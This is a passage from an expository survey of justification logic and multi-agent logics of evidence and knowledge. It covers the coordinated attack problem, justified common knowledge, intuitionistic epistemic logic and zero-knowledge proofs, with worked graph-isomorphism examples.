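Suppose the generals trust each other's signatures, so H can treat m₁ as proof that m₁ arrived. H acknowledges m₁ with m₂, G acknowledges m₂ with m₃, and each delivery adds one layer.

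| Message that arrives | What becomes true | In words |
|---|---|---|
| m₁, from G to H | m₁:_H del | H has a proof that m₁ arrived. |
| m₂, from H to G | m₂:_G (m₁:_H del) | G has a proof that m₁ is H's proof of this. |
| m₃, from G to H | m₃:_H (m₂:_G (m₁:_H del)) | H has a proof that m₂ is G's proof of that. |

The general who sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived. Bucheli and colleagues give a four-state model for the case where m₂ is the last message. A similar model for three messages has one state for each possible number of deliveries, since each general replies only after receiving the previous message.

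| Messages that arrived | Is del true? | G cannot tell it from | H cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | m₁ only | no other state |
| m₁ only | yes | none | m₁ and m₂ |
| m₁ and m₂ | yes | all three | m₁ only |
| all three | yes | m₁ and m₂ | no other state |

Suppose all three messages have arrived. G considers it possible that m₃ got lost. If it had, H would consider it possible that m₂ got lost, and if that had happened, G would consider it possible that m₁ never arrived. Common knowledge of del requires del to be true at the end of every such chain, but it is false at the end of this one. Each further message would only add a step to the chain, so no finite number of messages can make del common knowledge, even if they all arrive.

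This is the usual explanation of the problem, and it doesn't depend on evidence terms. Bucheli and colleagues also describe a case in which the generals are certain of the facts. There is a single state, del is true, m₁ is H's evidence for del, and m₂ is G's evidence for m₁:_H del. The only other evidence is what the axioms for terms require. Then t:_C del is false for every term t. If some t had to be evidence of common knowledge, replacing the terms with ordinary knowledge operators would yield the invalid law that if H knows del and G knows that H knows it, then del is common knowledge.

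They connect this case with an acknowledgement that reaches G without H's signature, so G does not accept it as evidence. The connection is loose, because in that story G would normally also consider it possible that H never got m₁, whereas in the model G considers only the actual state possible. But the model shows that someone can lack common knowledge because they lack a reason, even when del is true in every state anyone considers possible.

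For some statement P, it is consistent in this logic that a mutual proof exists at every finite level while no single term proves common knowledge of P. Peano arithmetic has a similar gap between a derivation for each number and one derivation for all of them.

Adding verification would let the generals avoid the problem too easily. Suppose G can verify all of H's proofs. When m₁ arrives, H can check its own proof, so !m₁:_H (m₁:_H del), and G can check it too, so !′m₁:_G (m₁:_H del). Let p be the pair of these two checks.

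| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₁:_H del → p:_E (m₁:_H del) | H's proof checker, verification and tupling |
| 2 | q:_C (m₁:_H del → p:_E (m₁:_H del)), for some term q | step 1 is a theorem, and every theorem has such a term |
| 3 | m₁:_H del → ind(q, p):_C (m₁:_H del) | step 2 and induction |
| 4 | m₁:_H del → (c·ind(q, p)):_C del | step 3 and a constant c for the reflection axiom |

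One message from G would then make del common knowledge. Bucheli and colleagues point out that verification rests on an unstated assumption that communication is reliable and immediate, since H's proof must be available to G. The axiom therefore cannot describe the generals, whose messengers may not get through. Sending a term for common knowledge would not help either, because the sender would again be unsure whether it had arrived.

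### Communication that changes the evidence

In these logics, m₁ only names a piece of evidence. The formal language cannot describe sending it or the steps from one delivery to the next. Bryan Renne's *Evidence Elimination in Multi-Agent Justification Logic* (2009) adds communication to the language by combining evidence terms with dynamic epistemic logic, which has operators for what is true after an announcement. In the simplest case, a public announcement of P removes the states in which P is false.

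Announcements of this kind remove possibilities, but Renne's logic can also remove evidence. Suppose G accepts an unsigned acknowledgement as evidence that H has received the time of attack, and then hears that the enemy has been sending forged ones. Removing the acknowledgement as evidence would leave G with no justification for thinking that H knows the time, unless G has other evidence for it.

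Kramer notes that the terms in Renne's later version of the logic support belief rather than knowledge. This belief obeys application and has a counterpart of the proof checker, but it lacks both reflection and consistency. An agent can therefore have evidence for something false, which is why eliminating evidence is useful. G may have been wrong from the start, unlike the guard in Kramer's example of a revoked pass, who was right until the permission changed.

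A logic can also let communication change an agent's evidence without giving up reflection altogether. In Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), *Providing personalized Explanations*, agent 1 explains a claim to agent 2, as an AI system might explain a decision to users with different backgrounds. Suppose agent 1 explains that C is true because B is, and B because A is. Agent 2 already has proofs t of A, d of A → B and e of B → C. After hearing the explanation, agent 2 can combine them into e·(d·t), its own proof of C. Agent 2 may not have had this proof before, because the logic drops the application axiom to allow for agents who fail to connect what they know.

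If agent 2 has no proof of A, it builds e·(d·x) instead, where the variable x stands for the missing proof. Reflection holds only for terms without variables, so e·(d·x) does not guarantee that C is true. If agent 1 then gives an explanation of A that agent 2 can follow, agent 2 replaces x with its new proof, and reflection applies to the completed term. Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation ends with agent 2 having a justification for the claim, as long as agent 1 is aware of some explanation that agent 2 can understand. As in LiP, reflection requires the agent to have everything it needs, but here the requirement is that the term contain no variables.

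Two recent papers treat groups and named proofs separately. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) studies knowledge and belief in groups that share evidence, and proves that its logic of group evidence is decidable. It has no terms for individual pieces of evidence, so its language cannot express explicit reflection. *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* (2026) has such terms but only one reasoner.

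### Kramer's objection and the reply

Kramer objects that Yavorskaya's and Renne's logics extend LP-like systems and inherit their limitations. He argues that these logics have no truth axiom that is sound for message passing, and that their agents cannot transfer truths that hold only in some states by sending messages. The logics also lack signature checking, which would let one agent verify another's claim to such a truth.

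On soundness, the models of LP² support the reply that Kramer's counterexample depends on his reading of "proof". In LP², n can be b's proof of "b has n" only if b has n, so the counterexample does not arise. The logic still separates one agent's proof from another's knowledge, because x:_1 P can be true when s:_2 P is false for every s.

His other two complaints are harder to answer. Before b receives n, LP² cannot express the claim that n would convince b. The evidence function may list a statement under n that b does not know, but no formula expresses this, and the function does not guarantee that b would know the statement after receiving n. The bridges do not help, because they apply to every proof in every state, whether or not a message has arrived. The complaint applies less to Renne's logic, whose announcements do represent communication. But an announcement is an event, while a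 message in LiP is also an object that an agent can keep, sign and pass on.

Kramer also counts the operations that each approach needs. With n agents, extending Yavorskaya's logic takes 3n operations for the agents' own sums, applications and proof checkers. Letting every agent verify and convert the proofs of every other takes another 2n(n−1). The total is

3n + 2n(n−1) = 2n² + n.

LiP needs n+1 operations, n for signatures and one for pairing. The comparison is 10 to 3 for two agents and 210 to 11 for ten.

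The arithmetic is right, but the comparison depends on Yavorskaya's choice to give each agent separate operations and on including every possible bridge. LP² without bridges has six operations. Achilleos uses the same three for any number of agents and puts the agent's name only on the colon, so conversion becomes t:_i F → t:_j F and needs no new symbol. His notation also lets any term serve as a proof for any agent, which Kramer finds that Yavorskaya's logic does not allow. LiP needs fewer operations partly because its agents draw all inferences without help, so a pair can replace both sum and application.

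Kramer does see a use for Yavorskaya's conversion operations between communities, rather than between individual agents. In LiP, the members of a community have common knowledge of what each message would prove, but two communities may not agree on what counts as a proof. He suggests that conversion could allow them to communicate.

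## Evidence that every agent accepts: logics in which provability does imply knowledge

Yavorskaya's conversion axiom gives agent 2 a proof of its own for everything that agent 1 can prove. Artemov and Nogina, in *From Logic of Proofs to Evidence-Based Logics of Knowledge*, take a more direct route. They keep the single stock of terms from the Logic of Proofs (LP), which belong to no agent in particular, and add an ordinary knowledge operator K_i for each agent i. The connecting axiom is

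t:F → K_i F, for every agent i.

In these logics, if t is evidence for F, then every agent knows F. This inference from proof to knowledge failed for agent b, who never received the random number n. It is valid only if "evidence" means something that every agent has available and accepts.

### One stock of evidence

In the basic system, the terms satisfy the axioms of LP, and each K_i satisfies the laws of S4. Agents therefore draw consequences from what they know, know only truths, and know that they know them. Explicit reflection, t:F → F, does not need a separate axiom, because t:F implies K_i F, which implies F.

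The evidence also lets agents know what other agents know. For agents a and b, the argument uses LP's proof checker, which turns evidence t for F into evidence !t for t:F.

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t:F → !t:(t:F) | proof checker |
| 2 | !t:(t:F) → K_a (t:F) | connecting axiom for a |
| 3 | t:F → K_b F | connecting axiom for b |
| 4 | K_a (t:F) → K_a K_b F | a knows step 3, since it is a theorem |
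| 5 | t:F → K_a K_b F | steps 1, 2 and 4 |

Repeating the argument gives "a knows that b knows that a knows F", and so on for any finite number of levels. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* concludes more generally that, in such a setting, any information with a justification is common knowledge.

### Justified knowledge and common knowledge

In 2006 Artemov studied the system that results from replacing every term with a single operator J, which obeys the laws of S4 and the connecting axiom JF → K_i F. *Forms of Generic Common Knowledge* (Antonakos 2013) describes JF as common knowledge of F that arises from a proof or from other evidence the agents have agreed to accept. J does not specify the evidence, but Artemov gave an algorithm that takes a derivation in this system and puts suitable terms back in place of J, much as he had done for S4 and LP.

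John McCarthy and colleagues had arrived at equivalent systems by 1978 without a notion of evidence. They added an imaginary agent called "any fool" and assumed that everyone knows whatever this agent knows. Antonakos proved that the two approaches give the same logics, although "any fool" is the least informed member of a group and J is more like an authority that everyone trusts.

Like JF, ordinary common knowledge, written CF, implies every finite level of knowledge about knowledge. But CF is equivalent to all those levels taken together, while JF can be false when all of them are true. Suppose a and b sit facing each other under a lit lamp, and each sees the other looking at it. They have common knowledge that the lamp is on. But if they have agreed to accept only what the caretaker writes in a logbook as evidence, and the caretaker has written nothing, they have no justified knowledge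 that it is on.

In a state model, JF requires F to be true in every state where CF requires it, and possibly in others too. In the lamp example, the extra state is one where the logbook is also blank but the lamp is off. Neither agent considers this state possible, but the logbook does not rule it out. JF therefore implies CF, but the converse fails.

The missing law is the induction axiom, F ∧ C(F → EF) → CF, where EF means that everyone knows F. In a system where J and the agents obey S4, adding the corresponding axiom for J makes J behave exactly like C.

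Antonakos also proved that the difference often does not matter. Let G, H and F be formulas that contain neither C nor J. Then

G ∧ CF → H is a theorem about common knowledge exactly when G ∧ JF → H is a theorem about justified knowledge.

If G ∧ JF → H is a theorem, then so is G ∧ CF → H, because C obeys all the laws of J. For the converse, suppose that G ∧ JF → H is not a theorem. Then some model has a state in which G and JF are true and H is false. Since JF implies CF, CF is also true in that state, so G ∧ CF → H is false there and is not a theorem either. This is a conservativity result, meaning that using C instead of J adds no new conclusions of this form.

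J is enough for the muddy children puzzle. Two children, a and b, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. A parent announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are muddy. Both answer that they don't know. Let A mean that a is muddy and B that b is. Everyone accepts the announcement, the answers, and the fact that b can see a, so these are justified knowledge. Child a can then reason as follows.

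| Step | What a knows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If b knew ¬A, b would know B. | b heard that A or B is true |
| 2 | b does not know B. | b's answer |
| 3 | b does not know ¬A. | steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | b knows A. | b can see whether a is muddy |
| 5 | A | what b knows is true |

The first step requires that a know that b knows the content of the announcement, and this follows from JF for any accepted F. No step requires proving that something is common knowledge.

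In coordinated attack, by contrast, C appears in the conclusion. The argument about the generals G and H concluded that if they attack, then it is common knowledge that the message arrived. The conservativity result therefore does not apply, and the corresponding argument for J fails. The generals might attack with common knowledge that the message arrived, even though no evidence they had agreed on would establish that it had.

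Where J suffices, a practical reason to prefer it is that automated proof search is easier. Antonakos notes that systems with J have derivations without the cut rule, which introduces intermediate lemmas that need not appear in the conclusion. Yegor Bryukhov built a theorem prover for one such system. Deciding whether a formula is a theorem is EXP-complete for common knowledge with two or more agents. Some specialists conjectured that this is easier for J, but Antonakos gives no proof.

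### An agent that has never seen the evidence

Suppose again that the source sends n to a and nothing to b, and let S be "a or b has n". Having n would convince anyone of S. If we write n:S for that reason, the connecting axiom yields K_b S. But K_b S is false, because b cannot rule out that neither agent has n.

The assumption that evidence is available to everyone fails here. One can respond by rejecting the axiom or by denying that n is evidence in the sense the axiom requires. Artemov and Nogina's logic requires the second response. This keeps the axiom, but a's private possession of n no longer counts as a case of n:S, so the logic needs another notation for what a has and b lacks.

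Sending n to b privately does not solve the problem, because a would not know that b had received it. K_a K_b S would then be false, although the derivation above makes it true. Because of the proof checker, everyone must have the evidence and also know that everyone has it, as they would if the source posted n on a board that a and b watch together.

To gain knowledge from evidence, an agent must also accept it. Suppose the source posts a signed notice that the office will close early, and b reads it but suspects a forgery. The notice is available to b, and b may know that a believes it, but b does not know that the office will close early. In Kramer's Logic of Interactive Proofs (LiP), the reviewers already agree on what each message would prove, so a message can fail to convince an agent only if it doesn't reach that agent.

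Using a single body of evidence for all agents also makes LP's application operation riskier. In LP alone, combining Alice's proof of F → G with Bob's proof of F yields the harmless statement that the two proofs together establish G. With the connecting axiom, that statement implies that Alice and Bob both know G, even if neither has heard from the other.

Mathematical theorems pass the test only because of logical omniscience, which makes b know them whether or not b has seen a proof. Artemov and Nogina describe evidence-based knowledge as free of logical omniscience, but that applies to t:F, which requires producing a term t. The operators K_i still assume omniscience.

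### Knowing without a proof

Conversely, Kramer's observer has knowledge without proof. This observer, c, saw n reach a but has neither n nor any other message that would convince an absent judge.

This contradicts the claim that whenever an agent knows F there is some t with t:F, but not the converse, t:F → K_i F. Artemov and Nogina's logic has no axiom for the first claim, so K_c F can be true when t:F is false for every t. The example therefore counts only against the philosophical claim that all knowledge rests on proofs.

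One could defend that claim by calling the observation itself evidence, but only with terms that belong to particular agents, as in Yavorskaya's logics. Without them, if o stood for what c saw, o:F would imply that the judge, who was absent, also knows F. The defence also changes the claim, because knowledge would then rest on reasons, some of which nobody can pass on, whereas a proof in Kramer's sense can be passed on.

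### When truth means having a proof

For intuitionists in the tradition of Brouwer, to assert A is to have a proof of A. A proof of A → B is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and ¬A means that a proof of A would lead to a contradiction. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (Artemov and Protopopescu 2016) adds an operator K to intuitionistic logic. KA means that someone has verified that A has a proof, but the verification need not supply the proof. Besides the laws of intuitionistic logic and the usual K(A → B) → (KA → KB), the system has two axioms.

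| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| A → KA | What has a proof is known. |
| KA → ¬¬A | What is known cannot be false. |

In classical logic, A → KA would mean that the agent knows every truth. In intuitionistic logic, it requires only a method that turns a proof of A into a verification that A has a proof. Artemov and Protopopescu's method is to check the proof. Checking a proof x of A yields a proof that x proves A, which is the strictest kind of verification.

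KA → A fails because it would require a method for turning any verification of A into a proof of A. Most mathematicians know Fermat's last theorem on the authority of experts and could not produce a proof. Or suppose you find on the subway that your wallet is gone and someone has cut open your backpack pocket. You know that somebody stole it, but you have no idea who. A constructive proof that somebody stole it would have to name a person and show that this person did it.

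People still cannot know falsehoods, even though KA → A fails. Someone who has verified that A has a proof can be sure that nobody will refute A, which is what ¬¬A expresses. In classical logic ¬¬A is equivalent to A, so the second axiom, KA → ¬¬A, becomes K_a φ → φ from the state model. In intuitionistic logic A is stronger than ¬¬A because it requires the proof itself.

A model with two stages of inquiry, u and a later stage v, makes the difference precise. Suppose A has a proof at v but not yet at u. KA is true at a stage if A is true at all of that stage's audit stages, which are the present or later stages where the agent's verification could be audited. Let v be the only audit stage for both u and v. Then KA is true at u but A is not. This is possible because u is not one of its own audit stages, whereas the classical model counts the actual state among those where A must be true. A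 → KA still holds in every model of this kind, because once A has a proof, it keeps it at all later stages.

On this reading, KA → A means that whoever knows something has a proof of it. So the stolen wallet and Kramer's witness are counterexamples to the same claim, and A → KA is the intuitionistic analogue of t:F → K_i F. Su (2026), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic IEL with Justification*, includes both principles in systems with the axioms of LP, those of Artemov and Protopopescu, and t:A → KA. In a system with all of these, t:A → KA also follows from the other axioms, since t:A implies A and A implies KA.

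### Several provers with different proofs

Artemov and Protopopescu's system has one knowledge operator, K, and leaves open whose proofs make a statement true. They do consider a related difficulty, which is whether a proof exists before anyone has carried it out. Brouwer and Heyting took proofs to be mental constructions, so a proof exists only once someone has carried it out. Dag Prawitz and Per Martin-Löf treat proofs as timeless objects. A → KA holds on Brouwer's view if K means actual knowledge, and on Prawitz's view if K means that one could come to know A. It fails if proofs are timeless but knowing requires awareness, because a proof may exist that nobody has noticed.

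With several agents, the same mismatch arises even without assuming that proofs are timeless. Suppose agent a has constructed a proof of A and agent b has not heard of it. If a's proof is enough to make A true, then A → K_b A fails. One can restore the axiom by making all proofs available to every agent, or give it up and specify more exactly which proofs each agent has.

In *Intuitionistic modal logics*, Balbiani (2025) keeps the axiom in his logics of this type, in the form p → [α]p for every group α of agents, where [α]p means that p follows from what the members of α know between them. A group can have a single member, so each agent knows whatever is true. The axiom is sound because the models have one order of stages for all agents, along which statements become true and stay true, and an agent's verifications can only concern stages further along that order. All agents have the same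 proofs, though they can differ in what they have verified without a proof.

*Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (Lewitzka, 2020) does not assume that every agent has access to every proof. K_i φ means that agent i has found access to a proof of φ, for instance by understanding it or becoming aware of it. A proof of K_i φ is a pair (s, t), where t is a proof of φ and s is i's access to t. K_i φ → φ is valid because the pair contains a proof of φ, but φ → K_i φ is not, because a proof of φ does not come with access to it. Both results are the opposite of Artemov and Protopopescu's.

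Lewitzka's agents can therefore have different proofs, but they share some, since he accepts □φ → K_i φ, where □φ means that φ has an actual proof. He assumes that every agent has immediate access to actual proofs, which an idealised mathematician has already carried out. The other proofs are only possible, and accessing them may take effort. A proof that a has found and b has not must be merely possible. As in Artemov and Nogina's logic, proof implies knowledge only for the proofs that everyone shares.

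### Accepted evidence and good evidence

In all these systems, evidence that satisfies the axiom is both good and accepted. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov, 2018) separates the two properties. Its models assign to each term the set of statements it justifies, and t:F is true when F is in the set for t. They also mark some terms as accepted by the agent and some as knowledge-producing. A knowledge-producing term may justify only true statements. The agent believes F if some accepted term justifies F, and knows F if some term that is both accepted and knowledge-producing justifies F.

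His main example comes from Bertrand Russell. In 1912, a man correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's surname starts with B. That Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman, but the man has Mr Balfour in mind. Let P be the statement that the surname starts with B, r the reason based on Bannerman, and w the one based on Balfour. Both r:P and w:P are true, but the man ignores r, which is knowledge-producing, and accepts w, which is not. So P is true and he believes it, but he does not know it.

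To confirm this, Artemov must rule out other terms that might give the man knowledge of P. In the model, the only terms that are both accepted and knowledge-producing are built from logical axioms by application. Artemov changes P from true to false and keeps the basic evidence the same. Every term still justifies the same statements, and terms built from logical axioms still justify only truths. These terms therefore cannot justify P in the changed model, so they did not justify it in the original.

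Explicit reflection holds for both reasons in this model. The formula w:P → P is true because w justifies only P, and P happens to be true. So a reason can satisfy reflection without giving knowledge. Artemov gives a mathematical example in which someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, a method that doesn't justify the equation even though the equation is correct.

Operators without terms cannot describe the example adequately because they do not name reasons. The man has an accepted reason for P, and there is a knowledge-producing reason for P, but it does not follow that he knows P, since the two reasons are different.

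Artemov's models have one agent, but we could extend them to treat n. Let n be a knowledge-producing reason for S, and give each agent its own set of accepted terms, with n in a's set but not in b's. Then n:S is true and a knows S. If b has no other reason for S, b does not know it. The general axiom t:F → K_i F fails, but a conditional version remains, in which i knows F if t is knowledge-producing evidence for F and i accepts t. The extra conditions play the same role as possession in Kramer's conditional reflection, except that here an agent can also see evidence without accepting it.

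Artemov also gives up the assumption that agents know the model. In *Rebuilding Epistemic Logic*, he argues that ordinary state models depend on common knowledge of the model, since in them everyone knows whatever is true in all states. In the random number example, an agent in any state can have n only if the source sent it, so if b receives n, b immediately knows that the source sent it. A real recipient who had never heard of the source would learn only that it had received a long number.

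Artemov adds two assumptions to turn his models with several states into ordinary state models. The first is that all terms justify the same statements, so it no longer matters which term a formula names. The second is that if F is true in every state compatible with the agent's evidence, then some term justifies F. He regards the second as a form of knowledge of the model. If the terms include only evidence that one can show to others, the second assumption fails for Kramer's witness, who has excluded every state in which n did not reach a but has no term justifying that n reached a.

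Artemov leaves open how much several agents know about each other's accepted and knowledge-producing evidence. Separate sets of accepted terms for a and b determine that a knows S and b does not, but not whether a knows that b has not accepted n. Agent a would have to find this out before deciding whether to send n.

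## Zero-knowledge proofs: becoming convinced without obtaining the proof

In Kramer's logic, agent a can convince b that it has n by signing n and sending it, but then b has n too. Cryptographers avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs. A prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true through a conversation that gives the verifier nothing else it could not have produced itself, but the verifier has to accept a small risk of being deceived.

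### Interactive proof systems

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined such conversations in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They compared ordinary proofs to those that can be written in a book, and interactive proofs to those that can be explained in class, where listeners may ask questions.

The prover P and the verifier V are machines that both read a statement x. P has unlimited computing power. V can toss coins but must finish in time polynomial in the length n of x. After exchanging messages with P, V accepts or rejects. The system must meet two conditions for every constant c, once n is large enough.

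| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | If x is true and P follows the rules, V accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/n^c. |
| Soundness | If x is false, V accepts with probability at most 1/n^c, whatever P does. |

Cryptographers call an error probability negligible if, for every c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as n grows. These probabilities depend only on V's coin tosses, so V has to trust its own coins but doesn't need to trust P.

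Soundness guarantees only that V will probably reject a false statement, so "if V accepts x, then x is true" is not a law. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, explain why this weakness is unavoidable. Without coins, V could be convinced only of statements in NP, those with short written proofs that are easy to check. Zero-knowledge systems that never accept a false statement exist only for problems that V could solve alone with a fast randomised algorithm.

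### A protocol for two graphs

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one gives the other. Let G₀ have the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let G₁ have the lines 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. P has a renumbering s that turns G₀ into G₁ and wants to convince V that one exists without revealing s. Each round of the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues has three messages.

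1. Commitment: P picks a random renumbering r, applies it to G₁ and sends V the resulting graph H.
2. Challenge: V tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, and asks P how to turn that graph into H.
3. Response: P sends r if V chose G₁, and the combination "s, then r" if V chose G₀.

V then checks the answer. Suppose P's renumberings are as follows.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, from G₀ to G₁ | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
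| r, from G₁ to H | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| s, then r, from G₀ to H | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

H has the lines 1–3, 2–4 and 3–4. If V asks about G₀, P sends the last row. V uses it to turn 1–2 into 2–4, 2–3 into 4–3 and 3–4 into 3–1, which are the lines of H.

With four points, V could find s by trying all 24 renumberings, but this becomes impossible for large graphs. Even so, the problem serves mainly as an illustration, because deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic is usually very easy in practice, as Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

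Now suppose P is cheating, and G₁ instead joins point 1 to each of the other three. No renumbering turns G₀ into this graph, because no point of G₀ has three lines. P must send H before seeing the challenge, and H cannot be a renumbered copy of both graphs. If P sends a copy of G₀, it can answer only if V asks about G₀. P therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2, and k rounds with probability at most (1/2)^k. For k = 20, this is 1/1,048,576.

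This is the chance that a cheater passes the test, which differs from the chance that the statement is false once P has passed. Suppose V initially gives the graphs a one-in-a-million chance of being isomorphic, and expects P to cheat if they are not. After 20 successful rounds, V should think the graphs about as likely to be isomorphic as not. Ten more successful rounds would raise the odds in favour of isomorphism to about a thousand to one.

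### What the verifier could have produced alone

After the conversation, V has a record of every H, every challenge and every response. To show that the record is worthless to V, Goldwasser and colleagues measure knowledge by what V could not have computed itself. Random bits contain information but no knowledge in this sense, because V could have generated them by tossing coins. They give the example of a reporter who wonders whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. There is no point in calling if the reporter could have written the same conversation at home.

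A program called a simulator writes V's side of the conversation without P's help. This is easy if V follows the rules. The simulator tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, randomly renumbers that graph to get H, and writes down the challenge it can answer. Since the graphs are isomorphic, a random copy of one is also a random copy of the other, so H does not reveal which graph the simulator started from. The simulator's records therefore have exactly the same probabilities as real ones.

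A dishonest verifier might inspect H before choosing its challenge. Goldreich and colleagues handle this by letting the simulator run the dishonest verifier as a subroutine.

1. The simulator guesses which graph the verifier will ask about and makes H from that graph.
2. It gives H to the verifier and reads the challenge.
3. If the guess was right, it records the round. Otherwise it resets the verifier to the start of the round and tries again.

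H is independent of the guess, so the guess is right half the time, whatever the verifier's strategy. A round takes two attempts on average, so 20 rounds take 40. Discarding the failures does not distort the record, because failed and successful attempts look the same to the verifier. The protocol is therefore perfectly zero-knowledge. A weaker version, computational zero knowledge, requires only that no polynomial-time test can distinguish simulated conversations from real ones.

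Running the simulator therefore lets V compute anything it could compute after talking to P. The simulator does not help a cheating prover, who cannot reset a real verifier after receiving a challenge it cannot answer.

A protocol for showing that two graphs are *not* isomorphic illustrates why dishonest verifiers need separate treatment. V secretly picks one of the graphs and sends P a random copy, and P says which graph it came from. If the graphs were isomorphic, P could only guess. An honest V already knows which graph it picked, so it learns nothing more. But a dishonest V could send a graph of unknown origin, and Aaronson notes that V might then learn something new from P's answer. Goldreich and colleagues give a more elaborate protocol that prevents this.

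This second protocol is also unusual because P may have no proof to withhold. Nobody knows a general way to write short proofs that two graphs are not isomorphic, so P relies on its computing power.

### Why the record does not convince a third party

Suppose V shows a judge the record of 20 successful rounds. The judge can check every renumbering, but V could have produced the same record with the simulator. V was convinced because it chose each challenge at random after H had arrived, and the record does not establish this. In the non-repudiation protocol that Studer analysed, by contrast, B could show the judge a signature that only A could have made.

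V could not reassure the judge by announcing a public rule for computing each challenge from H, because the simulator works for every strategy V might follow. A forger would retry each round until the rule produced the challenge it had prepared for.

If P must instead send all 20 graphs at once, and an unpredictable rule computes all the challenges from them together, a forger would need about a million attempts. With 100 graphs, forgery would be hopeless. The record could now convince a judge, but the retrying simulator would be as slow as the forger, so V would have gained something it could not have produced itself.

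### A proof exists, or the prover has one

The graph protocol shows that a renumbering exists. The difference between this and the prover having one matters when the prover's computing power is limited. There is little difference when that power is unlimited, because such a prover knows everything about its inputs by definition, as Feige, Fiat and Shamir observe in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (1987).

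Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, gives the example of 26,781, which is 113 times 237. For much larger numbers, fast tests can show that factors exist without finding any. Everyone may then know that a number has factors while only one agent, P, has them. Another proof that the factors exist would be useless, but a proof that P has them could identify P. Feige and colleagues proposed identification schemes of this kind, based on what they call proofs of knowledge, as distinct from proofs of membership, which show only that a statement is true.

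A program might store its secret in any form, so a proof of knowledge is defined by whether the secret can be extracted from the prover's answers, rather than found in its memory. A program called a knowledge extractor does this by running the prover and resetting it. *Cryptographic Protocols under Quantum Attacks* (2011) describes how to extract the secret from two successful conversations. In the example, the extractor receives H, queries P about G₀ and gets "s, then r". It resets P to the moment just after sending H, queries it about G₁ and gets r. The combined renumbering sends point 1 to 2, and r sends 3 to 2, so s must send 1 to 3. The extractor finds the rest of s in the same way.

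V gets only one of the two answers for each H. If P used the same r in two rounds, V might get both answers and could then work out s.

*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) gives the definition in its current form, which includes a knowledge error κ. If a prover convinces V with probability p greater than κ, the extractor must get the secret from the prover, though this may take longer the closer p is to κ. One round of the graph protocol has κ = 1/2, because a prover without s can pass half the time. For k successive rounds, κ is (1/2)^k.

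This is a computational counterpart to Kramer's a k M. A prover has a secret, in the extractor's sense, if someone with complete control over the prover could extract the secret.

### Proving a theorem without showing the proof

Goldreich and colleagues also proved that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. One such statement is "F has a derivation of at most n symbols from these axioms", because anyone who has the derivation can give it to V to check. Aaronson adds that the zero-knowledge version is of comparable size. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes the result as highly convincing evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it.

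Zero-knowledge proofs also cover the case that Kramer's logic could not describe, where the proof the mathematician lacks is in someone else's notebook. The notebook's owner can convince the mathematician without revealing the proof.

The mathematician learns that a derivation of F exists, and needs existential reflection to conclude F. PA cannot derive existential reflection in general, but it can when the length of the derivation is limited to a fixed n. There are only finitely many candidates with at most n symbols, so PA can check them all. The two-case argument for explicit reflection therefore also works for "if F has a PA-derivation of at most n symbols, then F". The only remaining uncertainty is the small chance that P cheated.

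Programmers have built systems that do this for machine-checked proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) cites zkPi, a 2024 system by Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh that proves theorems stated in the proof checker Lean in zero knowledge. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* applies the extractor definition to proofs that no assignment of truth values makes a given formula true.

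Cryptographers also use a weaker kind of system called an argument. Goldreich and colleagues explain that its soundness condition covers only provers with limited computing power. A more powerful prover might be able to convince V of a falsehood.

### A prover is not an oracle

Goldreich and colleagues use an oracle to explain zero knowledge informally. After the conversation, V can compute only what it could have computed if a trusted oracle had told it that x was true. V would have no reason to question the oracle, which is correct by definition. But a prover might call every statement true, so V has to ask questions that a lying prover would probably fail to answer.

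Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz study a case between the two, where V consults an oracle over communication lines that an adversary can corrupt. If some of the oracle's messages arrive intact, this partial reliability can replace some of the testing, and V can solve every problem in PSPACE without tossing a coin. With an untrusted prover, a verifier without coins is limited to problems in NP.

In Kramer's logic, an agent gains knowledge by receiving the proof. The record of a zero-knowledge conversation cannot prove, in this sense, that P has s, because V could have made up the same record in a state where P lacks s. The order of events and the randomness of V's challenges convince V, but Kramer's states do not represent these as something V can observe.

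His logic would also leave V nothing to learn about the graphs themselves, because whether two given graphs are isomorphic is the same in all states. V would know the answer before the conversation began. In 1985, Goldwasser and colleagues criticised earlier logics of knowledge for this. Those logics gave agents unlimited computing power and dealt with events that only some of them had witnessed, such as a coin toss. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to describe what an agent with limited computing power can learn about something everyone can see.

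In his 2007 talk, Kramer proposed a definition of zero knowledge in modal logic. Through interaction, the verifier comes to know that there is some m that the prover knows to be a proof of φ, but there is no m such that the verifier knows that the prover knows m to be evidence for φ. The order of "knows" and "there is" matters, as it did for Bob and his password.

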